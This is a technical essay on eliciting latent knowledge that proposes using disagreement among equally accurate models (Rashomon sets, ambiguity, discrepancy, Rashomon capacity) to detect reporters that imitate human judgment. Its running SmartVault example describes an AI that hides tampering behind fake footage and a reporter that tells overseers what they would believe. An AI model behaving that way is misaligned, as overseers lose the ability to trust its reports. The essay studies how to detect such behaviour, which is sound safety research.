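# Using disagreement among equally accurate models to detect reporters that imitate humans

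## Two kinds of reporter that training cannot tell apart

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the model's output without appearing there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment. People can reward a model only for answers they can judge, and it can get a perfect score on those answers either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person would answer and giving that answer.

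Both kinds of model look the same in training. One idea for telling them apart is to train many models on the same answers and look for questions on which they disagree. This idea comes from statistics, where researchers have long known that very different models can fit the same data equally well.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's central component is a *predictor*, a model that takes in footage from a camera in the room and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, and the vault executes the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

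Some sequences produce good footage but lose the diamond. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the untouched room in front of the lens. The search ranks plans by footage alone, so it does not penalize these. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the vault's own AI could find ways around them.

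Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips some time later. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have something in its internal state that tracks the screen. Here, saying that the predictor "knows" a fact means roughly that some feature of its computation varies reliably with the fact, and that this improves its forecasts. Christiano and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of knowledge. They decline to define knowledge formally because they think the failures they care about are too blatant to depend on a precise definition.

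To get at that knowledge, ARC adds a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans supply the training answers while a weak AI runs the vault, because they can then follow everything that happens, including thefts and clumsy attempts at tampering. ARC hopes that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault and humans can no longer follow what happens.

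Whether it does depends on how it arrives at its answers. ARC describes both the predictor and the human as reasoning with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and reports the matching human category. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and reports what a human would conclude.

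Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *o*(*z*) the actions and footage recorded in that state, and *q* a question. The direct translator computes *T*(*q*, *z*). The human simulator computes *H*(*q*, *o*(*z*)), so it depends on the state only through what a human would see. If two states contain the same actions and footage, the human simulator must give the same answer for both, but the direct translator can give different answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), a review of 197 proposed solutions, describes two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond.

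The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still there?"

| Case | Footage | Fact, as the predictor represents it | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | Robber carries the diamond off | Diamond gone | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden tampering | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond gone, footage false | No | Yes | No |

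### Why the loss does not separate them

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far a model's answers fall from the labels. Suppose humans label only the cases they understand, and label them correctly. Then for every training example *i* the label *y*ᵢ equals both *T*(*q*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) and *H*(*q*ᵢ, *o*(*z*ᵢ)), and so, whatever function ℓ scores an answer against a label,

Σᵢ ℓ(*T*(*q*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) = Σᵢ ℓ(*H*(*q*ᵢ, *o*(*z*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ).

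More data of the same kind does not help distinguish the two reporters. A held-out test set from the same source, the usual check on whether a model has learned the right thing, does not help either.

The training set could include hidden tampering, but someone would have to know the right labels. ARC considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches, and write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a human could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates this observer now makes mistakes in training. A reporter that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, makes none, but it still fails when the vault's AI exploits physics that no human knows. Training therefore still can't tell this reporter apart from one that answers truthfully. In ARC's analysis, the same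 problem remains if the humans have AI assistants, because a reporter can imitate the assisted humans.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because training then favours the human simulator. If humans reliably misjudge some kind of scene, the simulator reproduces the error and the direct translator is penalised for being right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about training with and without such mistakes, for idealised "robustly capable" agents that act optimally under every shift in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others *may* still produce the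 simulator. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the data do not determine whether the model has learned "this code is correct" or "the engineer would call this code correct". The two judgments differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

ARC was not very worried about label errors. It suggested penalising an answer only when a human finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative, and rechecking the few data points that most influence what the reporter learns. It worried more about the two reporters having equal loss. Which one training produces then depends on *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes training favour one of several models that fit the data equally well, such as the network's architecture, the optimiser or a penalty on complexity.

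This bias favours honesty only when a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. The translator may well be simpler at first, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's representation of the world moves further from the human one, and the human model stays the same size. ARC worked through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only total counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A translator must store the exact cell pattern behind each object, which takes space proportional to the number of cells in it. A simulator needs only the rules by which the objects behave, and these grow more slowly. Once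 the objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program. A penalty on running time has a similar problem.

These arguments establish that a good score on the labelled cases is no evidence of which kind of reporter training has produced. They don't show that real training runs usually produce human simulators. ARC was looking for any conceivable case in which a method fails, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a bad outcome is possible without estimating how likely it is.

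The distinction between translator and simulator is still in use, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models across a range of levels of oversight. The same problem arises in lie detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) deals with probes, small classifiers fitted to a network's internal activity. If a model always obeys when told to lie or to be honest, then the labels "the model received an instruction to lie" and "the model is lying" match on every example, and fitting a probe cannot reveal which of them it has learned. Examples where the labels differ can reveal this, provided there are enough of them alongside the examples where the labels agree.

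### The Rashomon effect and the proposal

Breiman (2001) described this kind of situation in *Statistical Modeling*, well before ARC's report. Many different models often reach about the same lowest error, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about them.

Breiman's simplest example is a regression in which an analyst looks for the best equation using five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the best. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Neural networks behave the same way. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on simple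 three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect implies a statistician could not work out which model had generated the data. With reporters, a human produced the labels by looking at footage, so the human simulator is the model that generated the data. Even a perfect method for recovering that model would therefore recover the wrong reporter. Fitting the labels better doesn't help, and any evidence that distinguishes the two reporters has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

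Breiman treated the multiplicity of good models as a nuisance, and one of his fixes was to combine many models' predictions into a single, more stable one. Later researchers have been more interested in how these models differ. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme. Researchers now call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, and use the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions within it.

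The proposal applies this to reporters. The method is to train or sample many reporters that fit the human answers equally well, search for inputs on which they disagree, and treat those inputs, or the reporters on one side of the disagreement, as suspect. Combining the answers, as Breiman did, would discard the evidence. If nine reporters out of ten imitate humans, a majority vote on the hidden-tampering case would be "yes, the diamond is there". Disagreement can be measured without knowing the true answer, so the method can be used even on hidden tampering, where there are no reliable human labels.

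This works only if the collection contains both kinds of reporter, the search finds inputs on which they give different answers, and there is some way to tell which is which.

The collection could easily fail. If inductive bias favours human simulators strongly enough, a thousand training runs will all yield human simulators. They will all answer "yes" when the diamond has gone, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. ARC made much the same objection in 2022 to schemes that select reporters for agreeing with one another. Breiman's 32 solutions show that random starting weights can produce variety, but a varied set of reporters could just as well all be imitating a person in different ways.

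The two kinds of reporter agree on the training data by construction, so the inputs that separate them have to be *off-distribution*, or unlike the training data. In Breiman's examples, by contrast, the models already differ visibly on the data at hand. This requirement also leaves open which off-distribution inputs to try. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) lists, among the hard cases a solution must handle, action sequences that lead to undetectable tampering and have nothing in common, as far as a human can see, with those that lead to detectable tampering. A search that varies familiar tricks might never find such a sequence.

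Telling the reporters apart is a separate problem, because when one answers "yes" and another answers "no", their answers don't show which one is the translator. In 2021, ARC suggested treating an action as problematic if any reporter in a varied collection reports tampering. But reporters other than the two ideal types can also have a good loss. One may imitate a careless observer and another a careful one, and the two will disagree about ambiguous footage of a safe diamond. Others may fit every label and answer off-distribution questions more or less at random. A disagreement can therefore mean that the predictor represents something the humans cannot see, or only that two imitations of a human differ.

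## The set of equally accurate models and its measures of disagreement

Searching for reporters that fit the human answers equally well but disagree with each other requires definitions of "equally well" and "disagree". Statisticians use several definitions of each. Some definitions of "equally well" would exclude the direct translator before the search for disagreement begins.

### What belongs to the set

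Let *F* be a class of models and *L*(*f*) the average loss of model *f* on some dataset. The Rashomon set with tolerance ε is

R(ε) = { *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε },

where *f*₀ is a reference model, usually the member of *F* with the lowest loss. An analyst has to choose the class, the reference, the loss, the dataset and the tolerance.

The class is usually one architecture with every possible setting of its weights. For reporters, it consists of functions that take a question and the predictor's internal state and return an answer. If the class is too simple to compute the translation from the predictor's terms into human ones, the set contains no direct translator, however generous the tolerance. The set may still be large. Parikh (2026) points out in *Why are there many equally good models?* that a restriction that rules out the true model can leave many approximations that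 fit about equally well. Ganesh and colleagues object that most definitions hold the class and the prepared data fixed, although developers make choices about both. With reporters, a developer could also vary which layer of the predictor the reporter reads, or which people supply the labels.

The choice of reference model matters because, if the humans make predictable mistakes, the model with the lowest loss on their answers is a perfect human simulator. A tolerance measured from the best model is then measured from the human simulator. The alternative is a fixed ceiling on the loss. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) treats both versions and calls the sets measured from a best model "anchored". *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) defines the set by a ceiling, but in practice derives that ceiling from a reference model because the lowest achievable loss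 is unknown. For reporters, a fixed ceiling such as "at most 0.1% errors" has the advantage that it does not tighten when training finds a better human simulator.

Selecting models by loss gives a different set from selecting them by accuracy. Training usually minimises a smooth loss, while users care about the share of right answers. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) warn in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that the models close to optimal on one measure can differ a good deal from those close to optimal on the other. Ganesh and colleagues define the set by a list of metrics, each with its own threshold, so that two models count as equivalent only if they are close on all of them.

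The dataset can be the training data, a held-out validation set, as in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), or in theory the whole population the data come from. None of these covers hidden tampering. Testing reporters therefore requires two datasets, a labelled one to decide which reporters belong to the set and an unlabelled, off-distribution one to measure how far they disagree. Most of the statistical work uses one dataset for both. Marx and colleagues, for example, use the term predictive multiplicity only when models conflict on the training data. If two classifiers agree on every training point but rely on different variables, Marx and colleagues count this as the Rashomon effect without predictive multiplicity. A direct translator and a human simulator also agree on correctly labelled questions while relying on different variables.

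### Why the set is large

Parikh sorts the causes into three kinds. Statistical causes come from small or noisy samples and fade as data accumulate. Structural causes come from the learning problem itself and remain however much data of the same type is added. Procedural causes come from how people train the models, such as using random starting weights or stopping before the loss has settled.

Noise is the most studied cause. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios (the fraction of a model class that lies in the Rashomon set). Noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between training and test performance. Analysts respond by choosing simpler model classes, in which a larger fraction of the models does about equally well. Rudin adds that the Rashomon effect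 may be weaker for problems without noise. Noise should contribute little in the SmartVault, because people label only the scenes they understand.

Easy problems produce large sets for another reason. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a low-noise collection of handwritten digits on which almost any machine-learning method performs well because the classes lie far apart. A visible theft and an untouched diamond are also far apart. Parikh uses the same dataset to argue that wide margins *reduce* multiplicity. The two claims are compatible if Parikh uses "multiplicity" to mean conflicting predictions. Nearly every reasonable model succeeds on MNIST, so the set is large, but its members mostly give the same answers on that data.

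Parikh's account of missing data comes closest to the reporter problem. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the available kind of data is consistent with a range of values and more of it would never narrow that range. The effect of a medical treatment is an example if an unmeasured trait influences both who gets treated and who recovers. Parikh describes partial identification as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero. The labelled questions similarly lack cases of hidden tampering, so if the labels are correct, both reporters stay in the set even at ε = 0.

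A large set can contain little disagreement. In a neural network, reordering the *k* neurons of a layer, along with their connections, gives *k*! settings of the weights that all compute the same function, so many members of the set can be the same reporter with its neurons in a different order. The Rashomon ratio, on the other hand, can be small even when there is a lot of disagreement. For networks with millions of parameters, Hsu and du Pin Calmon estimated ratios of almost zero, although many inputs received conflicting scores.

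Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared the size of Rashomon sets with how much their members disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more across the pool and fewer networks came close to the best, but the predictions within those sets conflicted more. Shuffling the data or varying which neurons were randomly switched off during training generally produced larger sets whose members agreed more. The number of reporters that pass an accuracy test is therefore not a reliable guide to how varied they are.

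### How label errors set the tolerance

Suppose people label 100,000 training questions and are confidently wrong on 50 of them, in a way that a model can learn to predict. A perfect human simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and scores no errors. The direct translator answers those 50 questions correctly and is marked wrong on each, an error rate of 0.05%, so any tolerance below 0.05 percentage points excludes it. Random labeling mistakes matter less because the simulator can't predict them either, so they count as errors for both reporters and cancel in the comparison.

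The usual rules for choosing ε do not handle this well. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment. One of their methods for setting it uses a bootstrap confidence interval, found by recomputing the error on many random resamples of the data. A perfect human simulator makes no errors on these labels, so it makes none in any resample. The interval therefore has zero width, and a tolerance taken from it excludes the translator. Hsu and du Pin Calmon note that such tolerances usually shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. With *n* = 100,000 and a constant of proportionality of one, the tolerance is 0.32 percentage points, which is more than wide enough to admit the translator. Both rules allow for chance variation in the sample, but the translator's extra errors come from a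 consistent difference between the labels and the truth.

Under log loss, the tolerance needed to admit the translator depends on how confident the models are. The loss on each answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the label. A translator that gives a wrong label probability 0.01 has a loss of −ln 0.01 on that question, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Fifty such answers add 230 nats to the total loss, or 0.0023 per question averaged over all the questions. If the simulator gives every label a probability of 0.99, and the translator does the same wherever it agrees with the label, then ε must be about 0.0023 or more to admit the translator. If the translator instead gives the wrong labels probability 0.0001, its loss on each is 9.2 nats, and it needs a tolerance of 0.0046 when the simulator is equally confident.

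A reporter's general confidence can outweigh all of this. A simulator that gives every label 0.99 has a log loss of 0.01 nats per question, about four times the translator's average penalty for the label errors. A translator that is 99.9% sure of every true answer has a lower log loss, about 0.0045 nats per question including the label errors, even though it disagrees with the 50 wrong labels. Under log loss, a reporter's inclusion in the set can therefore depend more on its confidence than on what it computes. Adjusting all reporters to similar confidence before comparing them would remove much of this effect.

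A larger tolerance admits the translator, but also many other reporters. If it allows 50 errors on 100,000 questions, the errors can fall on any 50 of them, and there are about 10¹⁸⁵ ways to pick those 50. The translator's errors are one of these patterns. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whenever a model makes errors, other models of the same accuracy could in principle make theirs on different cases. If only 40 of the training questions show clumsy tampering, a reporter that gets all 40 wrong is still in the set, although it is a worse guide to tampering than the human simulator. Under log loss, a reporter could also use up the same allowance by lowering its confidence from 0.99 to 0.988 on every question.

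The definition by Ganesh and colleagues permits separate thresholds for different kinds of scene. These would exclude the reporter that fails on clumsy tampering, but they could also exclude the translator. If all 50 label errors fall among 1,000 questions about reflections in the glass, the translator has a 5% error rate on that group while the simulator has none.

Fewer label errors would allow a smaller tolerance. Christiano and colleagues suggested training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, so that people give no verdict when they are unsure. They also noted that a higher error rate is acceptable if the reporter learns from less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably leave no errors among them. At the rate assumed here, 10,000 questions would contain five errors on average. The gain in efficiency also must not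 favour the human simulator, as it might if the reporter learned quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor.

### Measures of disagreement

Marx and colleagues defined two measures that later work uses widely. Both compare the set with a baseline model *h*₀ on *n* inputs. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one member of the set contradicts the baseline:

A = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *h* in R(ε) of 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)],

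where 1[·] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that could change if a single other member replaced the baseline:

D = max over *h* in R(ε) of (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity counts every input on which at least one model differs from the baseline, while discrepancy counts the most inputs on which any single model does. *Pairwise disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs, so it needs no baseline.

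The table applies these to four invented reporters that fit the labelled questions equally well. The question is "Is the diamond still there?"

| Unlabelled input | A: human simulator (baseline) | B: imitates a wary observer | C: direct translator | D: imitates a slightly wary observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dim footage, diamond safe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
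| Glare on the lens, diamond safe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fake screen, diamond gone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hacked camera, diamond gone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On every input except the first, at least one reporter differs from A, so ambiguity is 4/5, or 80%. B and C each differ from A on two inputs and D differs on one, so discrepancy is 2/5, or 40%. A and B differ on 2 inputs, A and C on 2, A and D on 1, B and C on 4, B and D on 1, and C and D on 3. That makes 13 conflicts in 30 comparisons, so pairwise disagreement is 43%.

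Removing the direct translator, C, lowers ambiguity to 40% and pairwise disagreement to 4/15, or 27%, but discrepancy stays at 40% because B differs from A as much as C did. Discrepancy also depends on the baseline, while ambiguity is the same for any baseline in the set. With C back in the set and used as the baseline, discrepancy is 80% because B contradicts C on four inputs.

Averaging disagreement over pairs of reporters can obscure a lone honest reporter. In the table, the reporters disagree most on the dim footage, where they split two against two even though the diamond is safe. Only one reporter dissents on the hidden-tampering inputs. With 99 identical human simulators and one translator, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs conflict on the fake screen, so pairwise disagreement on that input is 2%, yet ambiguity counts the input in full. A related measure from Semenova and colleagues, pattern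 diversity, averages over distinct patterns of answers in the set, so the 99 copies would count once. Ambiguity has the opposite weakness, since one erratic reporter can make every input ambiguous.

The choice of inputs matters more than the choice among these measures. Two yes-or-no answers to the same question can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the share of labelled data on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues express this as a bound, D ≤ 2*L*(*h*₀) + ε, where *L* is the error rate. In their illustration, four classifiers each get 25 of 100 points wrong, and any two differ on 50 points, the most the bound allows. On real data about rearrest after an offence, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17% of individuals, and 44% were ambiguous.

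Reporters fit their training data far better than this. If the baseline makes no errors and ε is 0.0005, discrepancy on the 100,000 training questions is at most 50 questions, regardless of which models are in the set. Low disagreement on the training data is therefore uninformative. Cases of hidden tampering have no labels, so this bound doesn't apply to them, and two reporters with perfect training scores could contradict each other on every such case.

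All three measures treat each answer as yes or no. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, object that this discards information the models' confidence could provide. Two reporters that put the probability of "yes" at 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing, while two at 0.99 and 0.51 count as agreeing. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), the user sets how far apart two probabilities must be to count as conflicting.

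Hsu and du Pin Calmon's *Rashomon Capacity* avoids a threshold. It treats each model's output on an input *x* as a probability distribution *h*(*x*) over the possible answers, and measures how widely these distributions spread:

*m*(*x*) = 2^C, where C = sup over *P* of inf over **q** of E[KL(*h*(*x*) ‖ **q**)], with *h* drawn from *P*.

Here **q** is the distribution closest on average to the models' outputs. Closeness is measured in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. *P* assigns a weight to each model, and the formula uses the weights that make the spread largest. The result ranges from 1, when all models give the same distribution, to the number of possible answers, when each answer has at least one model that is certain of it.

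For a yes-or-no question, reporters at 0.51 and 0.49 have a capacity of about 1.0002, and reporters at 0.99 and 0.01 have one of about 1.89. The capacity is calculated with the weights on the reporters that make it largest, so adding 98 copies of the human simulator doesn't lower it when one reporter confidently disagrees. Hsu and du Pin Calmon also proved that, for any given input, the full capacity can be calculated from a subset with at most as many models as there are possible answers. A yes-or-no question therefore needs only two reporters from the set, the one most inclined to "yes" and the one most inclined to "no". These two have to be searched for, and any finite sample that misses them underestimates the capacity. The capacity is also small for moderate conflicts. Reporters at 0.7 and 0.3 give opposite answers, but their capacity is only 1.09.

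### The shape of the set around one model

A calculation can show how far reporters might disagree without training a second one. Let θ be a trained reporter's parameters and δ a small change to them. Near a minimum the loss has no slope, so to second order

*L*(θ + δ) ≈ *L*(θ) + ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The Rashomon set then consists of the changes with ½ δᵀ*H*δ ≤ ε. This is an ellipsoid, short where the loss curves steeply and long where it is nearly flat. For ridge regression, a linear model with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the set is exactly an ellipsoid.

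Take a linear reporter whose output on input *x* is θᵀ*x*. The change δ moves the output by δᵀ*x*. To find the largest possible movement, let *u* = *H*^½δ. The constraint becomes ‖*u*‖² ≤ 2ε and the movement becomes *u*ᵀ*H*^(−½)*x*, which is largest when *u* points the same way as *H*^(−½)*x*. The maximum is

√(2ε · *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*).

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, derive this formula to tell someone refused a loan what to change so that every equally accurate model would approve their next application. The formula gives the prediction of the model least favourable to the applicant.

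Let 2ε = 0.01, and let *x* have length one. If *x* lies along a direction of curvature 1, the output can move by √(0.01/1) = 0.1. If it lies along a direction of curvature 0.0001, the output can move by √(0.01/0.0001) = 10. Suppose the output is a log-odds score and the reporter gives a 99% probability that the diamond is there. Lowering the score by 0.1 reduces this probability to 98.9%, and lowering it by 10 reduces it to about 0.4%. For the second input, the set therefore contains reporters that give opposite answers with near certainty.

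A direction has low curvature when the training inputs barely vary along it. For a reporter, this can be the direction in which human-visible and latent features differ. Suppose a reporter has two input features, *s* and *t*, each +1 or −1. The first indicates whether the footage shows the diamond, and the second whether the predictor represents it as present. The reporter's score is θ₁*s* + θ₂*t*, so a human simulator has weights (1, 0) and a direct translator has weights (0, 1). Suppose also that the labels follow the footage, the loss is half the mean squared error, and *s* and *t* differ on a fraction *p* of the training questions. The Hessian then has 1 on its diagonal and 1 − 2*p* off it. The curvature is 2 − 2*p* in the direction where both weights rise equally, and 2*p* in the direction where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. If the curvature in the second direction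 is 0.0001, the features differ on 5 in 100,000 training questions.

Hidden tampering has *s* = +1 and *t* = −1, so this input lies exactly along the low-curvature direction. The step from the simulator's weights to the translator's lies along the same line and adds 2*p* to the loss, because the translator contradicts the label on hidden-tampering questions. With ε = 2*p*, the formula gives a largest possible change of 2 on the hidden-tampering input, which is the distance from the simulator's score of +1 to the translator's −1. Here *p* represents the label errors from the earlier example. More label errors make the loss steeper between the two reporters, so the tolerance has to be larger.

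If the features never differ in training, *p* and the curvature are zero, so the ellipsoid extends without limit in that direction and *H* has no inverse. Turbal and colleagues make the formula work in such cases by adding a small constant α to every curvature. The largest change in the flat direction for an input of length one is then √(2ε/α). With 2ε = 0.01, this is 10 for α = 0.0001 and 1 for α = 0.01. The result therefore depends on the analyst's choice of α instead of the data, and this is the case that matters most for reporters.

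*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) measures how strongly a model's output on a new input responds to parameter changes along the flat directions, which are those left after the method finds and removes the directions of high curvature. The method never divides by a curvature, so near-zero values cause no problems. On four small datasets, the correlation between this score and the actual spread of predictions in ensembles of twenty networks trained from different random seeds ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

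A high score still doesn't identify hidden knowledge, because any feature that hardly varied in training, such as a timestamp or the colour of the vault's walls, produces a flat direction.

### Where the approximation fails in deep networks

The ellipsoid is accurate only for small changes, and reversing a confident reporter's answer takes a large one. Suppose a reporter gives a correct label probability 0.99, and a change in its parameters lowers this to 0.01. The loss rises by about 4.6 nats, but a second-order expansion around the original score predicts a rise of about 0.5. The ellipsoid can therefore include reporters that make far too many confident errors to belong in the set. For additive models, which sum a separate effect for each variable, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) starts from this ellipsoid and adjusts it to fit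 inside the true set. That method relies on the set being convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and the set for deep networks is not convex.

Deep networks also have many separate minima, and an ellipsoid describes only the region around one of them. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal loss need not be close together. Parikh cites findings that curved paths of nearly constant loss often connect distinct minima, so good solutions form winding valleys. An ellipsoid fitted at one point extends in a straight line, so it leaves the valley at a bend. If a human simulator lies at one end of such a valley and a direct translator at the other, the curvature around the simulator may not reveal the translator.

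Turbal and colleagues apply their formula to neural networks by freezing every layer except the last, whose output is linear in its weights. The reporter can then only reweight features that its earlier layers already compute. If training produced a human simulator, those layers may encode everything about the footage but nothing else that the predictor represents. In the two-feature example, this is equivalent to deleting *t*. The simulator and the hidden-tampering input remain, but no setting of the last layer is a translator, so the formula would indicate little room for disagreement.

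## Sampling models from the set

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) sorts the methods for obtaining models from a Rashomon set into those that enumerate the set, those that sample from it, and those that search it for a model with a desired property. Enumeration works only for a few simple classes of model. Sampling and searching leave out some members, so the disagreement they find among reporters is a lower bound on the disagreement in the full set.

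### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every tree in the set. It takes a dataset with yes-or-no features, a penalty λ for each leaf, and a tolerance ε. A tree's score is its share of wrong answers plus λ times its number of leaves. A tree belongs to the set if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible score.

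TreeFARMS first finds the best score, which sets the ceiling. It then builds trees piece by piece, counting the errors in the leaves it has finalized. Suppose the best score is 0.10, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the ceiling is 0.11. A partial tree with four leaves that already gets 8% of the data wrong will score at least 0.12 (0.08 + 4 × 0.01) however the algorithm finishes it. TreeFARMS therefore drops this tree and all its completions.

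The task would be infeasible without such shortcuts, since ten features and a depth of at most four allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. The set itself can also be huge. On data about rearrest, it contained 10¹² trees with one penalty setting and a 15% tolerance. TreeFARMS stores the set compactly by grouping subtrees with equal scores, and can sample trees uniformly from it.

A complete list also shows how much other methods miss. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampler produced 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrain on random subsets of the data produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from the other methods were not good enough to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues could not have known how little the samplers covered without the full list, as they point out, and no such list exists for neural networks.

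PRAXIS, a newer algorithm described in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the whole set. It estimates how good a partial tree can become by completing it with a quick heuristic, and drops the tree if the estimate exceeds the ceiling. The heuristic can overlook a good completion, so PRAXIS can miss members of the set. On 22 datasets where exact enumeration was feasible, it still recovered more than 98% of the set on average. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took about 34 hours. On four datasets too large for exact methods, retraining on random resamples for the same amount of time found at most a small fraction of the trees that PRAXIS found.

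To use either algorithm for reporters, someone would have to convert the predictor's internal state into a few hundred yes-or-no features. A tree of depth five uses at most five of these features for any one answer. If determining the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state requires thousands of variables, even a complete list of good trees contains no direct translator.

### Additive models and linear probes

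A linear probe is the simplest common reporter for a neural network. It multiplies each number in the predictor's internal state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. This is logistic regression, and its loss is convex, so there is only one basin (a region of weights from which going downhill on the loss leads to the same low-loss area), and it contains the whole set.

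The ellipsoid method for additive models in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* suits linear probes too, because fitting an additive classifier is also a form of logistic regression once each variable's bins are fixed. To fit an ellipsoid inside the set, the algorithm repeatedly draws models from the ellipsoid and makes its volume as large as possible, with a heavy penalty whenever a drawn model exceeds the loss ceiling. After this one optimisation, drawing more models takes almost no computation. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows that additive regression with squared error does not need the optimisation, because its set, like that of ridge regression, is exactly an ellipsoid.

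Random draws from the ellipsoid are a poor way to find disagreement. Suppose the probe takes 4,096 numbers as input. A point drawn uniformly from a ball in 4,096 dimensions typically lies only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the radius from the centre along any chosen direction. The same proportion holds for an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball. So for any one input, a typical random probe changes the score by about 1/64 of the largest possible amount, and the most extreme of 1,000 probes changes it by about 5% of that amount.

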